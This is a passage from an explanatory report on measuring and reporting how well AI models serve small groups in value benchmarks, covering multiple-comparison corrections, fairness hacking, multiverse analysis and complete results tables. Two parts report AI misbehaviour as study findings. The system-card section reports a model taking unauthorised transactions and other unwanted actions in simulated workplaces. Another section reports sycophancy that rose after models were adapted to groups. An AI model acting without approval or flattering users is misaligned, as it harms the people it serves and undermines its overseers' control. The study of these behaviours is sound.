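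The guarantee is exact only in large samples. In another test on artificial data with 100 to 400 observations, intervals meant to all contain the true values 90% of the time did so 81 to 85% of the time. With 100 observations, the method could also confirm only 15% of the groups that truly met the standard, compared with 74% with 1,600 observations.

### The cost for small groups

Every correction for multiple comparisons makes real failures harder to find. The next table shows the probability of detecting that a model agrees with 70% of a group instead of 80%, calculated with the normal approximation and a Bonferroni correction.

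| People in the group | One test | 20 tests | 60 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 23% | 5% | 3% |
| 50 | 43% | 14% | 8% |
| 137 | 80% | 47% | 36% |
| 400 | over 99% | 96% | 93% |

The chance of detection stays almost the same for a group of 400. It falls from reasonable to poor for a group of 50, and the test becomes nearly useless for a group of 20. Keeping an 80% chance of detection requires 137 people for one test, 254 for 20 tests and 297 for 60.

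Very large failures remain statistically significant after any of these corrections, but moderate failures in small groups may not. Model 1, for example, agrees with only 4 of the 20 members of group D, which gives a p-value below one in ten million against a standard of 80%.

### Choices that count as comparisons

A correction works only if researchers count all the comparisons they made, including those that don't look like tests. Suppose a researcher tries 30, 40, 50 and 60 as the age at which "older people" begins, and reports only the cut-off with the largest gap. The report contains one test, but the chance of a false alarm is above 5%. It would be 18.5% if the four tests were independent, but they overlap, so it is between 5% and 18.5%.

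*ForkSCOPE* (2026) summarises an argument known as the garden of forking paths, which holds that a p-value can be invalid even if the researcher runs only one test, because they may have chosen that test after seeing the data. Someone who notices that people over 60 seem badly served, and only then decides to test them, would have tested a different group if the data had come out differently. Merging small groups or dropping items after seeing the data creates the same problem. Published work often doesn't report these decisions. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (2024) found that researchers frequently omit minority groups and fail to document how they prepared their data.

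*Fairness Hacking* (Meding and Hagendorff, 2023) uses that term for making such choices to get a particular result. The practice resembles p-hacking, in which scientists try different analyses until one gives a significant result. But p-hackers want to find an effect, whereas a fairness hacker may be a critic searching for a group that looks badly served or a company searching for an analysis in which no group does.

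Meding and Hagendorff simulated 100 people with 1,000 random yes-or-no attributes and an algorithm that was equally accurate for everyone. Some attributes still showed large gaps in each direction, as one would expect from 1,000 comparisons. They then trained a model on an American survey of medical spending to predict how much people use health care, and measured its differences between racial groups in three ways. The survey had 134 attributes with two values each, so they also calculated intervals with a Bonferroni correction for 134 tests:

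| Measure | Difference | 95% interval | Corrected interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | −12.1% | −23.8% to −0.3% | −33.4% to 9.3% |
| Error rate | −6.4% | −10.1% to −2.7% | −13.1% to 0.4% |
| Statistical parity | −8.4% | −11.8% to −5.0% | −14.6% to −2.2% |

All three differences are significant before the correction, but only the difference in statistical parity (how often the model makes a positive prediction for each group) is significant after it. Meding and Hagendorff present this as a reason to adjust intervals, but it also shows that significance depends on how many tests are counted. Almost any auditor would have chosen race in advance, and one who planned to test only race would not need to correct for the other 133 attributes. A company could therefore make a racial gap look uncertain by adding dozens of irrelevant attributes to its audit and properly correcting for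 all of them.

### One model scored in 28 ways

A multiverse analysis shows how much these choices matter. Researchers list the reasonable options for each decision behind a result, calculate the result for every combination, and publish the whole range. The method comes from psychology. In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023) applied it to models that use census data to predict whether Americans have public health insurance.

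The researchers built models in 61,440 ways and evaluated each model in 28 ways. An evaluation could compare white people with everyone else or keep racial groups separate, include or exclude certain groups, and use the full test data or one of six subsets, such as Los Angeles County or only American citizens. The score was the largest difference between groups in either the share of positive cases the model identified or the share of negative cases it got wrong. It ranges from 0, the fairest result, to 1.

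Changing only the evaluation moved the score by at least 0.9 for 94.51% of the models, and from 0 to 1 for 5.80%. Simson and colleagues examined one model with a typical amount of variation. It scored 0.638 when they used all the data and kept the groups separate, but a perfect 0 under a different evaluation.

Some of this spread probably comes from the bias of extreme scores again. When the groups are separate, the measure uses the largest gap between any two of them, and the smallest racial group made up only about 0.01% of the training data. A handful of people in the test data can push the measure close to 1 by chance. Merging the groups removes that noise, but it also hides any real failure in a small group. The analysis shows that the choice of grouping greatly changes the score, but it doesn't show which score is closest to the truth.

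A value benchmark with three possible age cut-offs, two rules for merging small groups and four sets of items would have 24 versions. If the same group comes last in 22 of them, the result doesn't depend much on these choices. If it comes last in only three, researchers should report which three. However, all 24 versions use the same respondents, so a group could come last in most of them because of who happened to be sampled.

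### Naming groups first and checking with new people

Meding and Hagendorff recommend that researchers decide which attributes to test before they see the data, ideally in a public registration, and label any later findings as exploratory. Naming a few groups in advance also makes the tests more powerful. With five named groups instead of 60, detecting a fall from 80% to 70% takes about 200 people per group instead of 297. But this approach misses groups that researchers didn't think of, so they still need some way to search for unexpected failures.

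Researchers can also start with a single test of whether the groups vary more than chance would explain. For 20 groups of equal size, they can take each group score's difference from the mean of the group scores, square it, divide it by the squared standard error of a group score, and add up the results. If all groups have the same true score, the total averages 19 and exceeds about 30 only 5% of the time.

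This test is good at detecting many small differences. If the true scores of 20 groups of 50 have a standard deviation of 5 points, it detects the variation about 60% of the time, while separate tests with a Bonferroni correction flag at least one group about 38% of the time. But it is worse than separate tests at detecting one badly served group. If 19 groups are at 80% and one is at 60%, the overall test detects a difference a little under half of the time, while the separate tests flag the failing group about two-thirds of the time. The overall test adds up the distances for all the groups, so 19 good results dilute one group's failure, as they do in an average. Researchers who test individual groups only after a significant overall result could therefore miss the kind of failure that worst-group scores are supposed to reveal.

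The most reliable remedy is to confirm a suspected failure with data from people who weren't in the original search. A group that scored lowest by chance is no more likely than any other to have bad luck again. Cherian and Candès suggest using half the data to find groups that look badly served and the other half to test them. Researchers can then search through any number of groups, because only the few they check in the second half count as tests. But each stage has half as many people, which makes results for small groups even less reliable.

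Recruiting new people from the suspected groups is more efficient. Suppose there are 60 groups of 50 people, and the model agrees with 80% of the people in each of 57 groups but only 60% in each of the other three. Researchers first select the groups that score below about 73%. A group whose true rate is 80% would score that low 10% of the time by chance, so they will select about nine groups, six of them by mistake. They then recruit 100 new members of each selected group and apply a Bonferroni correction for nine tests.

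Each of the three failing groups has about a 94% chance of being confirmed, and the chance of wrongly confirming any well-served group as failing is at most 5%. The procedure requires about 3,900 people. If the researchers had spread the same number evenly over all 60 groups and corrected for 60 tests, the chance of finding each failing group would have been about 77%.

### Whom strict correction protects

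An advocate for minority groups might object that these corrections mainly protect the developer. The tests assume that a model serves a group well until the data show otherwise. A failure is already hard to detect in a small group, and each additional group in the benchmark makes it harder. The developer can then truthfully say that no group had a significantly low score, even if the model serves several of them badly.

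The objection holds for a benchmark that runs only one strict test. The usual reply is that screening and confirmation can use different error rates. A false alarm at the screening stage leads to some extra recruitment, while a missed failure may never be discovered, so researchers should screen leniently and be strict only before they announce that a model fails a group. Cherian and Candès make a similar distinction. They allow a certain share of false flags but apply a stricter standard before certifying that a group is well served, because they consider a false certificate more harmful than a false flag.

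Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, compared a strict and a sensitive test for finding groups whose disparity exceeds a tolerated limit. They simulated 1,000 people in 26 groups, about 38 per group, and combined each test with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. When half of the groups exceeded the limit by a quarter of a standard deviation, the strict test found 19% of them, and an average of 4% of its flags were false. The sensitive test found 58%, and an average of 16% of its flags were false. The sensitive test seems the better choice for a first look, but when every group was exactly at the limit, it raised at least one false alarm in 90% of audits, compared with 5% for the strict test.

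The sensitive test raised a false alarm in 30% of audits where there was no disparity. This is partly because one of its components compares two random halves of the same group, which gives no information about how well the model serves that group. An ordinary test with a looser cut-off would avoid this flaw and may be better for screening.

The reply also depends on someone paying for the second stage. If researchers publish a list of possible failures but never recruit people to check them, the developer can dismiss the list as noise, and the groups on it are no better off.

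Putting the burden of proof on the developer meets the objection more directly. A developer who claims that a model agrees with at least 70% of every group then has to show that each group's true score is above 70%, and the correction for many groups makes this harder. If there are 20 groups of 50 people and every group scores 80%, the lower confidence limit for a single group is about 71%, but the limit that holds for all 20 at once is about 64%, so the data don't support the claim. With 400 people per group, the joint limit rises to about 74% and the data support it. Under this rule, having few respondents from small groups makes the claim harder to support, which gives the developer a reason to recruit more of them.

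## Reporting results so that minority failures stay visible

Researchers who have measured every group properly still have to decide what to publish. In the running example, Model 1 agrees with members of group D only 20% of the time, and several ordinary reporting choices would hide this from readers.

### How group D disappears from a report

If a report prints only the respondent-weighted average, 0.850 for Model 1 and 0.835 for Model 2, readers learn almost nothing about D. Adding one more number, the equal-group average, can alert them to a problem. Model 1's equal-group average is 0.650, which can be that far below 0.850 only if small groups tend to score worse than large ones. Model 2's two averages differ by less than 0.03. This check can miss a low-scoring small group if another small group has a very high score that offsets it. Even when the gap is visible, readers can't identify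 the low-scoring group from the two averages.

D's low score also disappears if researchers merge B, C and D into an "other" category. Model 1 then scores 0.73 for 300 people, with a 95% interval of 0.68 to 0.78. The model does far worse for the 20 people in D, but the merged result looks like a moderate, well-measured shortfall. Separate rows keep the failure visible, even if some of the intervals are wide. Researchers who have to merge groups can at least list which ones they merged and how many people were in each.

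Some researchers leave out groups below a size limit because scores for small groups are unreliable. A limit of 30 people would remove D, which has 20 members. Model 1's lowest score would then be C's 0.70, and its equal-group average would rise to 0.80, close to Model 2's 0.83. But D's 20 members were enough to show that Model 1 fits them very badly. A report should include every group's row and use the size limit only to decide how to label it.

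A gap is hard to interpret without the scores behind it. Model 2's best and worst groups differ by 0.09. Members of A disagree with the model 16% of the time and members of D 25% of the time, which is only about 1.6 times as often. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with the same gap, in which a system wrongly rejects 1% of women and 10% of non-binary people, a tenfold difference in error rate.

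Reports of a change in scores should also give the scores themselves. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-5 had 30% less political bias than earlier models. That percentage alone doesn't show how much bias remains or who still encounters it. A developer could cut Model 1's overall error of 0.15 by 30% without improving D's score at all.

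Ranks hide even more information. Model 1 ranks first on the average and Model 2 second, though their scores are 0.015 apart and their intervals overlap. If a report ranks the groups within each model, group D comes last for both, even though one model agrees with D's members 20% of the time and the other 75%.

Withholding respondent-level data hides failures within the published groups. Suppose Model 2 agrees with only 4 of the 20 oldest members of B, and with 164 of the other 180. B's score is still 0.84, and nobody outside the research team can score the oldest members separately. Wu and Bodhwani recommend publishing respondent-level or suitably disaggregated evidence whenever access, privacy and licensing permit. When those constraints prevent publication, researchers can offer to calculate scores for groups that outsiders propose.

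Open data also lets others check the original conclusions. Barocas and colleagues describe how the newsroom ProPublica published its data, code and design choices for a study of a program that predicts reoffending. Many researchers have since used them to re-examine the results.

### A complete results table

The next table keeps D visible. It adds a fifth group, H, from which the benchmark reached only three people.

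| Group | Respondents | Model 1 score (95% interval) | Model 1 contested-win rate against A | Model 2 score (95% interval) | Model 2 contested-win rate against A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 700 | 0.90 (0.88–0.92) | – | 0.84 (0.81–0.87) | – |
| B | 200 | 0.80 (0.74–0.85) | 30% (6 of 20) | 0.84 (0.78–0.88) | 45% (9 of 20) |
| C | 80 | 0.70 (0.59–0.79) | 20% (5 of 25) | 0.80 (0.70–0.87) | 44% (11 of 25) |
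| D | 20 | 0.20 (0.08–0.42) | 3% (1 of 30) | 0.75 (0.53–0.89) | 33% (10 of 30) |
| H | 3 | not measured | not measured | not measured | not measured |
| Respondent-weighted average, A to D | 1,000 | 0.850 (0.829–0.871) | | 0.835 (0.812–0.858) | |
| Equal-group average, A to D | 1,000 | 0.650 (0.597–0.703) | | 0.808 (0.753–0.862) | |
| Worst-group score | D: 20 | 0.20 (0.06–0.48) | | 0.75 (0.47–0.87) | |

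All of these figures are invented for illustration. The contested-win rates are for a separate set of yes-or-no questions, on which each model gives everyone the same answer. The score intervals assume one judgment per person.

The last row gives a range for the lowest true score among groups A to D. The range runs from the smallest lower limit to the smallest upper limit of intervals that hold for all four groups at once. For Model 2, C's interval overlaps with D's, so D may not have the lowest true score.

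Benchmark results should include the number of items behind each contested-win rate, because 3% of 30 items is stronger evidence than 0% of two. They should also state the reference rate used for comparison, because majority rule and equal treatment of groups imply different rates.

### "Not measured" and "no problem found"

Suppose both models agreed with all three respondents from H. Reporting only the score of 1.00 would make H look like the best-served group, but its interval runs from 0.44 to 1.00. A model that agrees with only half of H's members would still agree with all three respondents one time in eight.

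"Not measured" is the accurate label for a group with three respondents, because "no problem found" would imply that the benchmark had a reasonable chance of finding one. Leaving the row out would be worse, because readers wouldn't know that the benchmark had missed the group.

If researchers set a bar in advance, such as 0.65, they can give every group one of four labels:

| Label | Condition | Examples |
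|---|---|---|
| Below the bar | The whole interval is below 0.65 | D under Model 1 |
| Above the bar | The whole interval is above 0.65 | A and B under both models, C under Model 2 |
| Unclear | The interval includes 0.65 | C under Model 1, D under Model 2 |
| Not measured | The group has fewer than 15 respondents | H |

The minimum is 15 because that gives about an 80% chance of detecting that a true score of 0.30 falls below the bar of 0.65. A benchmark designed to detect smaller failures would need a higher minimum. Groups A to D keep the same labels even with intervals wide enough to hold for all four groups at once.

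A value benchmark could copy some features of *meval*, Sutariya and Petersen's toolbox for medical imaging models. The toolbox lets users set a minimum group size, and it calculates an uncertainty interval for each result where possible. Where it can't, its charts show a dashed line to indicate that the uncertainty is unknown.

### Reporting standards

Reporting separate scores for each group predates most value benchmarks. Barocas and colleagues call the practice disaggregated evaluation. They cite the proposal for model cards, documents that describe a model's performance and limitations, and point to medicine, where the US Food and Drug Administration requires clinical trial results broken down by race, gender and age.

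They contribute a guide to the choices behind such an evaluation, including who conducts it, which groups and measures it covers, and how much of it to publish. They want evaluators to document these choices and the reasons for them. They also distinguish confirmatory evaluations, which test stated hypotheses, from exploratory ones, which look for possible problems. They consider most well-known evaluations exploratory, and a reader who doesn't know this may mistake a possible problem for a proven failure.

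Publishing group results can change what companies do. *Gender Shades*, a study described by Barocas and colleagues, found that three commercial programs misjudged gender more often for darker-skinned women than for women overall or darker-skinned people overall. Later research found that the study had led the companies to address the disparities.

For value benchmarks specifically, Wu and Bodhwani propose a minimum reporting standard. Every result should state:

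- what the model is supposed to do with disagreement, such as cover the range of views or match their shares;
- whose judgments define success, and how researchers sampled those people;
- how researchers collected the judgments and the answers that people judged;
- how they obtained the model's answers or probabilities;
- which measure tests the claim.

Any conclusion about subgroups should also come with group sizes and uncertainty, next to the overall score. But a developer who draws no conclusions about subgroups can meet the standard with a single average, even if the model is meant for everyone. The standard would protect small groups better if it required group scores for any claim to serve a whole population.

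Wu and Bodhwani also counted how often research evaluates subgroups. Of the 70 works they collected, 29 had both a clear aim and real human data as the target. Some had several aims or targets, so the 29 papers produced 38 assignments. Of these, 17 used countries or regions as the target, 14 used subgroups and 7 used a whole population. None of the 14 tested whether a model covers the range of views within a subgroup.

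Subgroup evaluation is fairly common in this collection, at 37% of assignments. But Wu and Bodhwani point out that the count doesn't show whether the groups were large enough or whether any combined several attributes. They also caution that their collection doesn't represent the whole field.

### What developers publish

Developers publish system cards with new models to describe their tests and safeguards. Anthropic released a card on June 30, 2026, with sections on political bias and even-handedness, election integrity, and a benchmark for social bias in question answering.

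Anthropic's test of "even-handedness" measures whether a model treats opposing political viewpoints equally. Fortune (2025) reported one percentage per model from an earlier round of the test: 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. If a score of 94% means that 94% of the pairs of prompts passed, a model with that score could have failed every pair on a topic that makes up 6% of the test.

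The graders in this test were AI models, so the percentages don't show whether conservatives, liberals or members of a small religion would find the answers fair. The results also depend on which model does the grading. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* compares Claude's grades with GPT-5's on 250 prompts. The two graders disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't address the request.

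OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) gives separate results for users under 18 in six categories, such as self-harm and eating disorders. These scores measure how well the model follows OpenAI's rules for teenagers, which is useful for safety. Like the even-handedness scores, they don't compare the model's values with those of the people concerned.

The same card shows that developers can already break down an overall rate. In simulated workplaces, GPT-6 Astra produced an unwanted outcome in 3.4% of cases when it had no instructions about when to ask for approval. OpenAI also lists the rates for seven kinds of outcome, from 0% for destructive actions to 6.8% for unauthorised transactions. A table of group scores could use the same layout, with real people from each group judging the answers.

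The developer of a general-purpose model can't know every setting in which people will use it. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) argues that developers and the organisations that deploy their models should concentrate on gathering information rather than enforcing particular fairness outcomes. On this view, a developer would publish scores for many groups, and a hospital or school could check the scores for the groups it serves.

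### Uneven gains and side effects that cancel

A developer who finds a badly served group may retrain the model for it, and a single score can also hide the results of that retraining. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) adapted four small language models to 13 American groups defined by politics, gender, education, income or marital status, using three methods for a total of 156 conditions. They told the model which group the user belonged to, trained it to imitate replies that supported the group's most common survey answers, or trained it to prefer those replies to others.

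Groups within the same category, such as men and women, received the same amount of training data. The third method worked best, and it made the models choose every group's most common answer more often on new questions. But some groups gained more than others:

| Comparison | Difference in gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats over Republicans | 0.061 | 0.013 to 0.114 |
| Women over men | 0.063 | 0.025 to 0.099 |
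| Never married over married or partnered | 0.036 | 0.001 to 0.067 |
| Low income over high income | 0.024 | −0.023 to 0.061 |
| College graduates over high school or less | 0.012 | −0.034 to 0.059 |

Democrats started with a better fit than Republicans, and the gap between them roughly doubled. Men started ahead of women, but women overtook them. The differences by income and education could be due to chance.

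Zhao and colleagues also looked for changes in sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. They used seven measures, without telling the retrained models about any group. One measured how strongly a model affirmed people an online community had judged to be in the wrong. Adapting models to Republicans reduced this affirmation in all four models, while adapting them to Democrats increased it in three.

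In most adapted models, some of the seven measures rose while others fell, so a simple average made the changes look about half as large as they were. Under the third method, 9 of the 52 adapted models would have looked almost unchanged on that average, although at least one measure in each had moved by more than a standard deviation.

Reporting only the net change in accuracy can also hide errors within a single measure. When Zhao and colleagues challenged a model's first answer and asked whether it was sure, overall accuracy rose for three of the four original models after adaptation, but between 7% and 16% of answers changed from right to wrong.

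Zhao and colleagues warn that unequal gains don't prove unfairness, because some groups may have started further from the model's views or disagreed more among themselves. They trained each adapted model only once, so the intervals don't include variation between training runs. Their groups exclude some people, such as those who lean towards neither party. A developer who adapts a model to a group should still publish every group's scores before and after, and list each side effect separately.

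### Privacy, misused rankings and tuning to the list

Detailed tables can reveal how people in small groups answered. If a model answers "yes" to a question and scores 1.00 for a group of three, all three people answered "yes". Anyone who knows that a particular person took part then knows that person's answer.

Hiding only D's row may not protect the group's privacy, because readers may be able to work out its scores from the rest of the report. Model 1 agreed with 850 of the 1,000 respondents, including 846 in A, B and C, so it must have agreed with 4 of the 20 in D. To protect D, researchers would have to hide another row or round the average. They should also label D's row "withheld for privacy" so that readers don't confuse it with a group that the benchmark couldn't measure.

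Barocas and colleagues add that some people may not want researchers to evaluate a system for their group, because data that record group membership can be used against them. But restricting access to data can also hinder testing. *Gender Shades* limited its images to non-commercial use, so companies couldn't use them to test their own products.

Rankings of groups are also easy to misuse. A critic of group D might cite its low score as evidence that its members hold unacceptable values, but the score shows only that Model 1 and D's members often disagree, not which of them should change. Listing groups by size or alphabetically, rather than by score, makes this misreading less likely, and including intervals discourages readers from treating small differences as real.

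Developers can also use a published list of groups to decide which scores to improve. Suppose a developer retrains Model 1 until D scores 0.75, but this makes the model worse for the oldest members of B. The table will show the gain for D and may show no loss for B. Evaluators can guard against this by testing some groups that they don't reveal until afterwards, and by recruiting new respondents for each round. To limit false alarms, they can still name those groups in advance by registering the list privately with a third party.

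### One headline number and its companion

Comparing ten models for 20 groups produces 200 scores, and each developer can quote the group for which its own model comes first. Publishing a single headline number, using a measure chosen in advance, prevents this and gives buyers a clear ranking. The respondent-weighted average is also much more precise than a small group's score, so it reveals small changes between versions sooner. Model 1's average has a margin of about 0.02, while group D's interval covers more than 0.30.

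The average keeps these advantages when other results appear beside it. A one-line headline for Model 1 could read "Average 0.850; lowest group D, 0.20 (0.06–0.48), 20 respondents; one group not measured". The equivalent for Model 2 would give an average of 0.835 and a lowest-group score of 0.75 (0.47–0.87).

A buyer can also first reject any model whose worst-group score is clearly below a set minimum, then choose the model with the highest average among the rest. With a minimum of 0.65, the buyer would reject Model 1 and choose Model 2. A stricter buyer might require evidence that the lowest score is above 0.65. Model 2's range extends down to 0.47, so this buyer would reject both models until the benchmark had recruited more people from D.
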